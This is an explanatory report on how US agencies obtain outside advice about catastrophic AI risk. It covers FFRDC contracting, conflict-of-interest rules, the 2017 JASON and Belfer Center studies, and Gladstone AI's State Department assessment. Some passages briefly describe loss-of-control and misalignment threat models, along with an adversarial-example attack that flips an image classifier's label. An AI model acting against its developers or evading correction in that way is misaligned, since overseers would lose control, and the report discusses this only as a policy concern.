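# How contracted outside advisers have shaped US government views of catastrophic risk from AI

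## How the US government buys outside advice on dangerous technologies

US federal agencies often pay or ask people outside government to assess how dangerous a technology is. They have done this for nuclear reactors since the 1950s, later for laboratory research on dangerous viruses, and since at least 2017 for artificial intelligence (AI). The advisers have been small consultancies, think tanks, panels of professors, and staff on loan from universities and nonprofits. Some of their work concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, the breakdown of civilization or human extinction. Advisers on AI have mostly focused on two dangers. Weaponization risk is the risk that people use AI to carry out catastrophic attacks. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it.

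There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so officials who ask about the risk of one must rely on someone's judgment, which depends a good deal on who makes it. It therefore matters how an agency chooses its advisers, who checks their work, and what they have to disclose about other income. Congress and the agencies created most of the rules and procedures for these matters to buy trucks, software and engineering studies, and they do not fit forecasts of catastrophe well.

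### The routes to an adviser

The simplest way to buy outside advice is to contract with a firm. An office describes the work it wants, the agency advertises it, firms bid, and a contracting officer (the official with legal power to commit the agency's money) picks a winner. Most executive agencies follow the rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Open competition has been the default since the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, and an agency can award a contract without competition (a sole-source award) only under one of the Act's exceptions. The State Department hired Gladstone AI, a company of four people, for its 2024 report on AI.

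One of those exceptions to competitive bidding lets an agency maintain an essential research capability at a nonprofit or at a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a privately run body that works for a government sponsor under a long-term contract and special rules. There were 42 in July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), and in fiscal 2020 they accounted for $15.4 billion, about a tenth of federal research and development money. Most are laboratories, including Los Alamos. Ten are "study and analysis centers", which produce advice. An office can get work from an FFRDC without taking bids by placing a task order, which covers a single piece of work under the long-term contract.

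Agencies can also commission studies from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit whose oldest branch Congress chartered in 1863 to report on scientific questions whenever a government department asked. The agency pays for the study, but the committee members, many of them professors, work unpaid. Under a 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the Academies must publish the names of proposed members for comment and exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it. The agency does not control the committee's conclusions.

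JASON is a much more private group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics with security clearances. Since 1960, the group has spent part of each summer working on questions from the Pentagon and other agencies. JASON chooses its own members, who earn a fee for their time, and much of what they write is classified. The group is too informal to hold a government contract itself, so for many years the nonprofit MITRE held one for it.

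An agency can also borrow a person instead of buying a report. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to take staff on loan from state and local governments, universities, FFRDCs and certain nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by up to two more. For-profit companies cannot lend staff under the Act. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays the salary, and the agency may pay all, some or none of it. During the loan, the borrowed person is subject to the main criminal conflict-of-interest statutes, as a regular official is, and in general may not work on a matter in which the home institution has a financial interest. The Act contains few rules about where the home institution gets its money. A nonprofit can therefore lend someone to an agency and keep paying their salary with money from a donor who has strong views on the policy in question. This possibility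 led to a public dispute over AI staff in 2023.

Congress mostly uses these same routes indirectly, by ordering a department to commission a study. It used to have its own staff for such work at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office wrote about 750 reports under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The Republican majority that took over in January 1995 defunded the office, which closed that September, though Congress never repealed the law that set it up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has since taken on some technology assessment. Still, the closing is one reason a committee with a hard question about a new technology tends to rely on the executive branch's advisers, the Academies, or whoever offers a briefing.

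### What an FFRDC gets and what it gives up

Two of the most influential organizations in AI policy advice, RAND and MITRE, run FFRDCs. According to the Congressional Research Service, these centers differ from ordinary contractors in their access to data and the length of their contracts. A center may see government data and other suppliers' data that a normal contract would not allow it to see, including sensitive and proprietary material. Its contract runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review, five years at a time, without limit. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Because contractors run the centers, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply, which helps them recruit scientists who would not take a civil-service salary.

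The government also awards this work without competition, and the contracts can be large. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security gave RAND a five-year, $495 million sole-source contract to keep running one of its centers. MITRE got $862 million on the same terms in 2020 for another, and in 2023 the department raised that contract's ceiling to $1.42 billion. These figures come from GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024), an audit of how the department oversees the two centers.

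In return, a center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Before setting up a center, the sponsoring agency must make sure that no existing source could do the work as effectively, and that the agency itself has the expertise to judge the center's performance. The expertise requirement is awkward for AI, since an agency often seeks outside advice precisely because it has few people who understand the subject.

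The ban on competing also applies only to the center, not to its parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. RAND can bid for other contracts and accept grants and gifts, while its Homeland Security center follows stricter rules. Yet RAND employs the researchers and puts its name on the reports in both cases.

### One task order, from request to review

GAO's audit describes in unusual detail how a task order moves through an agency. The auditors sampled 118 of the 732 orders that Homeland Security placed with its centers between September 2014 and February 2023, and interviewed 17 of the managers in charge of them. One office in the department's Science and Technology Directorate supervises both RAND's center, which does policy and threat studies, and MITRE's, which does systems engineering.

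When a branch of the department wants to know how badly a new technology could go wrong, it names a program manager to run the project, and a contracting officer and that officer's representative to see that the contract's terms are kept. It then sends a proposal to the supervising office for an "appropriateness review". The reviewers check only whether the job is suitable for an FFRDC. GAO suggested that they also check whether someone else in the department is already doing the work, but officials replied that this was outside the purpose of the review. If the proposal passes, the supervising office certifies it, and the program manager takes a package of documents to the procurement office, which issues the order. The branch that requested the work pays for it.

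The center then does the study and delivers what the order lists, such as a report, data set or analysis. At the end, the program manager receives a survey for rating the work from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (exceptional) on 11 measures, including technical quality, timeliness, cost control, and objectivity and independence. The supervising office adds up the scores in a yearly assessment. In the fourth year of each five-year contract, it also writes a longer review, which the under secretary for science and technology uses to decide whether to renew the contract, open it to competition or end it.

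In the sequence GAO describes, the customer evaluates the work, and no experts from outside the center check whether the answer is right. Customer evaluation is a sensible way to find out whether a project such as MITRE's satellite link for Coast Guard ships works. It is a much weaker test of a study that estimates the probability of a catastrophe, because a manager may judge the report by whether it suits the office rather than by its quality.

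The office supervising the centers relied solely on surveys of program managers for performance information in its yearly assessments, but many managers did not respond. In fiscal 2019, every manager who received the survey about RAND's center completed it. By fiscal 2023, fewer than half did, and fewer than half completed the one about MITRE's center. Federal statistical guidance suggests that agencies plan to check for bias when they expect a response rate below 80 percent. The office had not checked for bias, and its staff told GAO that they had other priorities and knew from experience why managers did not reply.

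When the office replaced its yearly report with report-card-style slides in fiscal 2022, it also stopped analyzing the written comments. The slides for that year rated three results as only partly meeting the standard but did not explain why. Leaders of both centers said that nobody had shown them the yearly assessments for 2020 through 2022, although a department directive requires it. They did get feedback in quarterly meetings. Homeland Security agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and set out plans to follow them, with several of the plans running into fiscal 2026.

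### Conflicts of interest, and what the rules miss

In procurement law, a contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other business or ties could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. GAO, which also rules on disputes over contract awards, sorted these conflicts into three kinds in a 1995 decision, and lawyers have used its scheme ever since. The fullest official definitions are in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule that the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed in the Federal Register in January 2025.

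A conflict of interest known as "biased ground rules" arises when a contractor working on one government job shapes the requirements or the scoring for another. A firm would have this conflict if it helped an agency decide which safety tests AI models must pass and then bid for the contract to run those tests.

Unequal access to information means that a bidder has useful information from the government that its rivals lack. The drafters give the example of a contractor that sees a competitor's proprietary data while helping an agency close out finished contracts.

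Impaired objectivity is the conflict of interest that matters most for assessments of danger, because the rules on the other two mainly protect rival bidders. It arises when a contractor's financial or other interests, or some other incentive, could bias its advice. In the best-known recent case, the House oversight committee reported in 2022 that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the Food and Drug Administration and opioid manufacturers, in some cases at the same time. Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act that December, and the 2025 proposal was the agencies' attempt to carry it out.

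Under the proposal, a contracting officer who finds a conflict can disqualify the bidder, bar the contractor from certain later contracts, or write a plan for reducing the conflict into the contract. If the problem is impaired objectivity, the officer can also decide that the benefit of hiring the contractor outweighs the risk. The proposal also suggests preventing conflicts by defining the work so that it requires no subjective judgment. It says that such judgment is required for making recommendations, preparing requirements, and providing analysis, evaluation, planning or studies. A study of catastrophic risk consists almost entirely of these tasks, so that remedy would be of little use. Getting advice from more than one contractor, which the proposal also suggests, would suit such a study better.

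Some advisers also receive donations, which don't pass through a contract. The proposed rule would cover nonprofits as well as companies, and its definition of a conflict includes relationships with private and domestic entities, so in principle a think tank's donors could count. In practice, a contracting officer seems unlikely to act on them. Of the proposal's nine examples of impaired objectivity, two deal with foreign entities that might sway a contractor, and none mentions a domestic donor. An officer may not disqualify anyone on "mere innuendo and supposition", and a gift to a think tank's general budget seldom leaves firmer evidence of a conflict. A philanthropist who wants strict rules for AI, or an AI company that wants none, can fund an institute that later assesses the risks of AI for the government. RAND's donors became the subject of a dispute over this kind of funding.

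These rules don't cover advice that the government gets for free. A foundation can pay for a paper, and its authors can brief the officials concerned, without any review by a contracting officer. The examples also don't treat a settled opinion as an interest. Someone who founded a firm because they already believed that AI could kill everyone, or who has argued for years that the idea is nonsense, has no conflict of the kind the drafters describe unless money or another tie comes with the belief.

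### What the overhaul of the rulebook changed

The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025, when President Trump issued the executive order *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement*. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, first posted model texts for each part, and nearly all agencies adopted them as temporary departures from the old rules. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026. The proposals include a full review of the rules, with public input, at least every four years, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026). A second batch followed on September 18, with new versions of Part 9, on contractor qualifications, and Part 35, on research contracts. By then the council had begun eight of 12 planned rulemakings, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul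 Proposed Rules* (2026). Comments on the September batch were due by October 19.

The interim text mostly renumbered the rules for FFRDCs. A side-by-side comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows that they moved from section 35.017 to sections 35.401 to 35.409, under much the same headings: sponsoring agreements, and establishing, using, reviewing, and terminating a center.

The overhaul has so far done less about organizational conflicts of interest than Congress asked for in 2022. The interim version of Part 9, posted by the government as *FAR Overhaul*, still has its old subpart on these conflicts. The January 2025 proposal would have replaced it with a longer subpart in Part 3, including the new definitions and examples. The law firm Schwabe noted that the revised Part 3 omits this material and that the council plans to address it in a separate rulemaking. According to Prince,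 Ramish and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed Rule Overhauls Organizational Conflicts of Interest Rules for Federal Procurement*, the 2025 proposal grew in part out of one that the agencies published in 2011 and withdrew ten years later. Even the 2025 text would not have named a think tank's domestic donors.

### Three ways to use a report

An agency can follow all of these rules and still ignore the report. The Harvard sociologist Carol Weiss studied what officials do with the research they pay for. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) described seven patterns, which later writers, drawing also on other people's work, condensed into three.

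Advice is used directly when it decides a measure. Weiss thought this rare, because a study seldom answers the exact question an official faces at the moment of decision. Good evidence of direct use would be a specific measure, adopted after the report, that matches something in it that few other people were proposing. A memo or testimony from the official who based the measure on the report would be better still. Some rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. If an adviser recommends an unusual threshold and the same figure appears in a regulation, that is good evidence of direct use, provided the figure was not already in circulation.

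Conceptual use is slower. The advice changes how officials think about a problem, and they often cannot say later where the idea came from. Weiss called this enlightenment and warned that bad or oversimplified research spreads the same way. The evidence would be a change in vocabulary and assumptions between official documents from before and after the report, together with officials who name the report when asked what changed their minds. Conceptual use is the hardest of the three to prove, especially with AI, because the same officials were also reading newspapers, trying chatbots and meeting the heads of AI companies.

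Officials use advice symbolically when they cite it to support a decision they have already made, or when they order a study to delay a decision. The dates are the main clue. The use was probably symbolic if the decision came before the report, if officials quote the one convenient finding and ignore the recommendations, or if a department postponed a measure until a study was ready and then did nothing after receiving it. Different readers can use the same report in all three ways at once.

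Agencies collect little evidence of how they use the advice they buy. GAO interviewed 17 program managers at Homeland Security, and only one had ever discussed with the supervising office how his agency used the results of a finished order. The office relied largely on the centers for this information, and they choose 12 to 14 of their own projects to showcase before each five-year review. GAO recommended that the office also look at orders that had turned out badly. The department agreed and asked GAO to mark the recommendation as already carried out. GAO declined because the reviews the department had in mind tracked the progress of orders still under way, rather than what anyone had done with the finished ones.

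## Two studies of 2017 that disagreed: JASON for the Pentagon and Harvard's Belfer Center for IARPA

In 2016 several parts of the US government began asking what recent progress in AI meant for them. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which surprised many people in the field. In June the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, urged the department to adopt autonomous systems faster. The Office of Net Assessment, an internal Pentagon think tank, used its summer study to consider which questions about AI the department should be asking. In October the White House judged that general AI was at least decades away and that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy. CNA, which runs an FFRDC for the Navy, followed in January 2017 with more than 300 pages on AI, robots and swarms (Ilachinski 2020, *Artificial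 Intelligence*).

Most of this work was about using AI, but two studies from 2017 also considered the claim that AI might be an existential threat, meaning one that could end humanity. In January, JASON, the panel of academic scientists, told the Pentagon that the claim did not match the direction of research. In July, two authors at Harvard's Belfer Center, writing for the head of IARPA, an intelligence research agency, listed catastrophic risk as one of three things that national AI policy should address.

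### The Pentagon's four questions

The assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering sponsored the JASON study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The office's instructions, which appear at the back of the report, began by complaining that robots and other intelligent systems worked reasonably well in narrow, well-specified settings but badly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to the military. To fix this, the office wanted to develop a "science base" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans.

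Four questions followed. Had researchers made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire general knowledge? Had they made enough progress on reasoning and planning in open, partly known settings? Did they understand human social cognition well enough to build systems that people would trust and that could represent their users' goals? The last question was whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted, and it cited a 2015 open letter on AI signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others.

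None of these is a request to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The office was deciding what basic research to fund and already leaned toward AGI. David Han, the official who sponsored the work, titled his opening briefing "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence".

Han arranged for 17 people to brief JASON over three days in June and July 2016. Nine came from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig, from Google. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two best-known laboratories whose declared goal was AGI, sent nobody. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a prominent academic who had warned about loss of control, spoke on the last day about the prospects for general intelligence. All the briefings were unclassified, and JASON looked only at basic research, so it learned nothing about the systems the Pentagon itself was developing.

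The report names its briefers but not its authors. JASON members other than the chair and vice-chair don't acknowledge their membership, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Readers therefore could not check which of the scientists had worked on AI or had ties to companies that did. POGO put the program's cost at about $7 million a year for 12 to 15 reports, or very roughly half a million dollars each.

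### JASON's distinction between AI and AGI

JASON used "AI" to mean a group of research fields that work on specific tasks, such as computer vision, robotics and language processing. AGI was a research area within AI, with few people and little money, that sought machines with general abilities and long-term goals of their own. Hawking and Musk worried about AGI, but the rapid progress since 2010 had come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large datasets. JASON expected deep learning to affect AGI "only modestly".

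JASON argued mainly from the history of games. People had once thought chess required subtle human strategy, and then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with modest chess knowledge and very fast search. A newspaper article that year predicted that a computer victory at Go would be a sign of real intelligence. AlphaGo later won with neural networks, tree search and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to raise a score), but in JASON's view without any advance in general machine cognition. JASON applied the same reasoning to weapons, arguing that an "autonomous" drone followed rules, perhaps very complicated ones, and was not even a small step toward a machine that set its own goals.

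JASON concluded that claims of "existential threats" from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It cited no survey of computer scientists, but relied on a statement by the AI100 panel, a group of AI researchers convened at Stanford, which had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". The panel's claim was weaker, because a danger can be real without being imminent and the panel was looking ahead only to 2030.

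JASON answered no to most of the Pentagon's questions, sometimes with qualifications. It recommended "modest" spending on AGI and significant support for AI that helps people do their jobs better. It also wanted the department to label and save its own data for research, give researchers shared computing power, and keep enough knowledgeable staff to be a "smart buyer" of AI.

### Why neural networks were hard to verify

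JASON was much more concerned about the reliability of existing systems. Engineers expect to test a product, maintain it, find its faults and predict how it will fail. JASON called these properties the "ilities" (reliability, maintainability, verifiability and so on) and judged deep learning weak on all of them.

A deep-learning system consists of ordinary code, which programmers can check much as they check other software, and parameters, which are numbers set during training. There may be billions of parameters, and their values depend on the training data, its order, and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job end up with different parameters and will probably produce different outputs for unusual inputs. Nobody can work out from the parameters what a network will do with every possible input.

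JASON illustrated the problem with an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues. Their network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers calculated which small changes to the pixels would push the network most directly toward "gibbon", and added this pattern, which looks like random noise, at a weight of 0.007. The picture still looked like the same panda to a human, but the network now called it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON argued that with so many dimensions, there will always be pockets of inputs that a network gets wrong. The maker of a photo app might tolerate such errors, but the military probably could not.

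JASON told the Pentagon to support a proper discipline of AI engineering, and answered the question about the open letter by saying verification was "immature". This is hard to reconcile with its dismissal of existential threats some 50 pages earlier. The letter was largely an appeal for research on making AI systems do what people want, and JASON agreed that nobody yet knew how to check whether they would.

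Most readers took the JASON report as reassurance. Motherboard's headline, "Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity", was stronger than anything in the report. Steven Aftergood, who publicized the study at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that a robot revolt might be "permanently in the realm of fiction", which JASON had not claimed either. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter, told Motherboard he agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. The Pentagon said it read all JASON reports and considered them carefully when making investment decisions, but it named no decision that this one had affected.

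### A study with a client who did not pay

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan did the work for *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* while they were Harvard graduate students in public policy and business. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard's Kennedy School, published the report in July 2017. According to the report, their client was Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Matheny, who later ran RAND, had long been interested in the subject. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2007 had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction.

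CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank where Allen was a fellow, carried an article on its site describing the report as produced at IARPA's request, but Harvard bodies paid for it. The Kennedy School has master's students write a policy analysis for an outside client, which would explain how IARPA's director came to have the report without his agency buying it. Because IARPA did not buy the report, no contracting officer had to ask about conflicts of interest.

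JASON had examined the technology, while Allen and Chan looked mainly at history. They compared four earlier technologies that changed warfare (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) on destructive power, cost, complexity, the overlap between civilian and military uses, and how hard they were to monitor, then assessed how well the US government had managed each one. They concluded, among other things, that governments can manage arms races even when they can't avoid them, and that safety needs formal goals and enough money.

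The Belfer Center study set three goals for policy: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. For the third goal, Allen and Chan recommended that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies set up organizations dedicated to AI safety. They also recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, fund work on fail-safe technology, and that the government study which uses of AI it should try to restrict by treaty.

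Much of the report's 132 pages concerned more ordinary dangers, such as cheap drones, automated cyberattacks and forged recordings. The existential claim was brief and hedged, resting on "speculative but plausible hypotheses" about general AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The Washington Times (2017) nevertheless quoted it as an "alarming warning".

Historical comparison is a reasonable way to learn what governments do well or badly once a technology has proved powerful. It is poor evidence that AI will be that powerful, because Allen and Chan chose only technologies that had turned out to matter. They also offered no new technical evidence on whether anyone could build general AI, and JASON had done more work on that narrow point.

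### How far the question decided the answer

The two reports contradict each other less than their press coverage suggested, since one can believe that AGI is a long way off and also that the government should start preparing for it. Most of the disagreement comes from their different burdens of proof. JASON had to say whether the science existed in 2016, and the natural answer was no. Allen and Chan had to recommend policy for a technology that might become very dangerous, and a plausible hypothesis was enough for that.

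But the wording of the question does not explain everything. The Pentagon's instructions assumed that the military needed AGI, and JASON rejected that assumption. It advised the Pentagon, which wanted to build up the field, to spend little on it. This is decent evidence that the panel was independent, whether or not its forecast was right. JASON's remark about uninformed fears also went beyond the four questions, so the Pentagon's framing does not fully explain it.

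The panel's habits probably mattered too. JASON was good at telling officials that a proposed device would not work. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms-control official, recalled paying it $20,000 to look at the "hafnium bomb", which its backers said would put the force of a small nuclear weapon into something the size of a hand grenade. According to POGO, JASON found fatal flaws in the idea, and Congress soon ended the program. This kind of review works very well for a weapon that breaks the laws of physics, but AGI broke no known law. Whether it would arrive depended on how far existing methods would go with more data and computing power, and expertise in physics helps less with that question.

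Allen and Chan's judgment is harder to separate from their client's. They wrote for a man who took extinction risks seriously, and they recommended that the government do so as well. They may well have reached the same view without him. An agency could have tested the client's influence by putting the same question to both groups, which would have cost little by Pentagon standards.

A sponsor or adviser can also exclude general AI from a study before work starts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defense research center, limited one of its own AI studies to "Narrow AI not General AI". There are good practical reasons for such a limit, but a study with that scope does not assess the risk of losing control over a general system, so the omission is not evidence that the risk is low.

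### The two reports and the AI of 2026

JASON's forecast about AGI has held up poorly. As of 2026, general-purpose models built on deep learning write software, prove theorems, interpret images and carry out long tasks as agents. People still argue over whether to call this AGI. Either way, the effect on the field is far more than modest, and it came from methods that JASON had distinguished from AGI. The AI100 panel's reassurance that machines with self-sustaining long-term goals were unlikely in the near future also looks much weaker now that agents pursue goals for hours or days, although people still assign those goals.

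JASON anticipated much of what happened. It explained that networks improve when their size, their training data and the available hardware all grow together, and it expected that only large organizations would be able to do leading research. It estimated that training a network took between 10^18 and 10^21 operations. The largest models now take more than 10^26, at least a hundred thousand times as many. JASON also printed a photograph of a street accordion player and noted that no machine could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's tip bag, but added that deep learning might one day do so with enough data on human behavior. Current models handle such questions easily. JASON dismissed the danger by relying on the distinction between AI and AGI, although it recognized that the line between them was blurred and kept moving.

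JASON was not alone in thinking general AI was far off. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reported a general agreement among experts that it was many decades away. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017, after JASON had finished and a month before the Belfer report came out. JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars, which it thought were held back more by policy than by technology. The engineering took several more years.

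The chapter on verification has held up far better, and reading it alone would have prepared an official well for the next decade. Developers of much more capable systems still can't predict how a model will respond to every input, and methods for monitoring and aligning models remain imperfect.

Allen and Chan were right to expect AI to matter to national security on a large scale, and forged audio and video became a practical problem, as they warned. The existential threat is still a hypothesis. Rapid progress makes their advice to prepare look wiser than JASON's advice to keep AGI at the margins, but we can't infer from it how likely a catastrophe is, and Allen and Chan never gave a probability. Their main advantage was practical, because a safety organization would have been useful whether AGI came in ten years or fifty, while JASON's advice on AGI depended on AGI being far off.

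### What became of the proposed safety organizations

In April 2018, nine months after the Belfer report, the Congressional Research Service wrote that perhaps the most immediate policy concern among AI analysts was the lack of an independent body, in the Pentagon or elsewhere in government, to develop and enforce AI safety standards. The Pentagon also still had not created the center for AI and machine learning that the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company Alphabet, had recommended in 2016.

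The Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that June. The center's main job was to get AI into use across the armed forces, so it resembled the board's proposal more than Allen and Chan's. In December 2018 its director asked RAND for an independent assessment of the department's position in AI (Tarraf 2020, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*). The request was in the spirit of a study that Congress had ordered in that year's defense act.

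In 2023, the government created two bodies closer to the proposal. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center sits inside the intelligence community, as Allen and Chan had wanted, but it works more on protecting AI systems from theft and attack than on preventing accidents. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which was created to test models and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, did deal with safety, but in a civilian department. By 2023, six years had passed since the Belfer report, ChatGPT had appeared, and many other people were calling for government bodies on AI safety, so the resemblance is weak evidence that officials used the report directly.

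Conceptual use, in which research gradually changes how officials think, is more plausible because the people involved stayed in the field. Allen became director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019. In *National Power After AI*, the center's analysts Daniels and Chang (2021) thanked Allen for comments on their drafts, and the Belfer report had earlier credited Matthew Daniels. These connections show that the ideas could reach officials, but not how much of the officials' thinking came from the report.

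### The Pentagon tries to drop JASON

JASON's trouble with its sponsor came two years after the AI study and concerned the whole program. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, drew on an unnamed official to explain that any agency could order a JASON study by adding a task order to MITRE's five-year contract, which was due to run out on March 31, 2019. The Pentagon had been taking bids for a new contract since November and planned to announce the winner in mid-March, but it canceled the competition on March 28.

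According to the letter to MITRE, quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019), the research and engineering office now needed only one study, so a contract for many did not "make economic sense". A spokeswoman insisted that the department had not terminated anything, which was true only in the narrow sense that the contract was expiring by itself. The department said it might still hire the group for single jobs, perhaps one on electronic warfare, for which other contractors could also bid, Defense News reported in *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019).

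One study was not enough to keep JASON going. A person familiar with the program told Defense One that it was set up to do 10 to 15 a year. Without the shared contract, other agencies could not order studies either. The Pentagon could therefore cut off advice that the nuclear weapons program and the Census Bureau wanted, simply because it held the contract.

Officials told Inside Defense that Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, thought JASON was no longer worth the money and that the department had better sources of independent analysis. One person quoted by Physics World speculated that the group's disagreements with government policy had played a part. Neither account mentions the AI report, and nothing suggests that it was the cause. JASON had also clashed over its independence with an earlier sponsor, DARPA, which tried to appoint three new members in 2002.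 The group had always chosen its own members and refused. The Pentagon then moved JASON's funding from DARPA to the research and engineering office, which pulled out in 2019.

The panel survived because it had other customers and supporters in Congress. Representative Jim Cooper raised the matter at a hearing on April 9 with the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. That agency had three JASON studies planned or under way, including one on the aging of plutonium. On April 25 it offered a temporary contract that would last until January 31, 2020, Leone (2019) reported in *NNSA to Keep JASON on Life Support Through January*. In May, 28 lawmakers, mostly Democrats, wrote to the acting defense secretary asking for an explanation, according to Leone (2019) in *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*.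 Congress later passed legislation that helped restore the contract. Around the same time as the JASON dispute, the Navy abolished its 73-year-old Naval Research Advisory Committee, according to Lobner's (2019) history of the two groups.

The agency that orders a JASON study also owns the result and can keep it from the public, even when nothing in it is classified. The Agriculture Department did this with a 2016 report on evaluating crop production, which, according to Aftergood, it refused to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

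By 2026 the research and engineering office was paying for JASON again. That March it funded an order worth up to $7.0 million for a year of managing the group, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of federal contracts. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage JASON after August 27, when MITRE's contract was due to expire. According to the notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, JASON had about 70 members, compared with about 40 in 2019. The Pentagon planned to accept offers only from FFRDCs and similar research centers at universities, citing the need for unbiased research.

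## Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

In 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON whether the science for general AI existed. In October 2022 an office of the State Department asked instead how research on advanced AI could endanger security, whether by accident or on purpose. Gladstone AI, a four-person company in Alexandria, Virginia, won the award to answer that question. In February 2024 it delivered a 247-page plan that would, among other things, make it illegal to train AI models above a certain size. Some readers took the plan for the government's own view, despite a disclaimer on its first page.

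### From briefings to an award

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris used to run an AI startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. They told VentureBeat that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 alarmed them in 2020 because it suggested that developers could make AI much more capable just by training larger models. They left the startup, spent a year studying AI safety with researchers at the leading laboratories, and briefed defense and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. By late 2021 they were also running training courses on AI for senior American officials.

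Many officials at the early briefings agreed that the risks were serious but said handling them was another office's job, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. In late 2021 the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and has a mandate to look at emerging technologies. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 the bureau invited proposals for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

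HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) contains a notice that matches this account in bureau, month and amount, though it does not name the winner. On October 26 the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund offered one award of $250,000 for an assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI. The assessment had to cover deliberate misuse and accidents, including "misalignment", in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. American companies, universities and nonprofits had 33 days to apply.

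News reports called the award a contract, but the notice describes a cooperative agreement, a form of federal assistance closer to a grant, in which the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The procurement rules on organizational conflicts of interest do not cover such agreements, although recipients must disclose potential conflicts to the agency. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, an entry in a database of federal contractors, lists three awards to the company, all from the Air Force. It lists no State Department contract, as one would expect if the money came as assistance. The competition was open, but none of these accounts gives the number of other applicants.

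Gladstone was founded on August 23, 2022, two months before the notice, and registered for federal awards in March 2023, according to HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai*. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes the company as saying that its assessment was commissioned in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The bureau invited applications that October but accepted them until November 28, so the award must have come later. The authors say they worked for thirteen months, so they probably started in early 2023. Still, the bureau invited applications before ChatGPT made AI a popular worry, so it can't have been reacting to the publicity.

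### Interviews, workshops and an earlier survey

Gladstone AI talked with more than 200 people in government, AI companies, cloud providers, universities and safety organizations. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team had looked for every important group with an informed opinion, including skeptics, and had spoken to executives as well as safety researchers. The team also held workshops where experts on weapons of mass destruction from several agencies tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations. The report therefore got more outside criticism than many commissioned reports do, although the workshop critics worked for the government, which had commissioned it.

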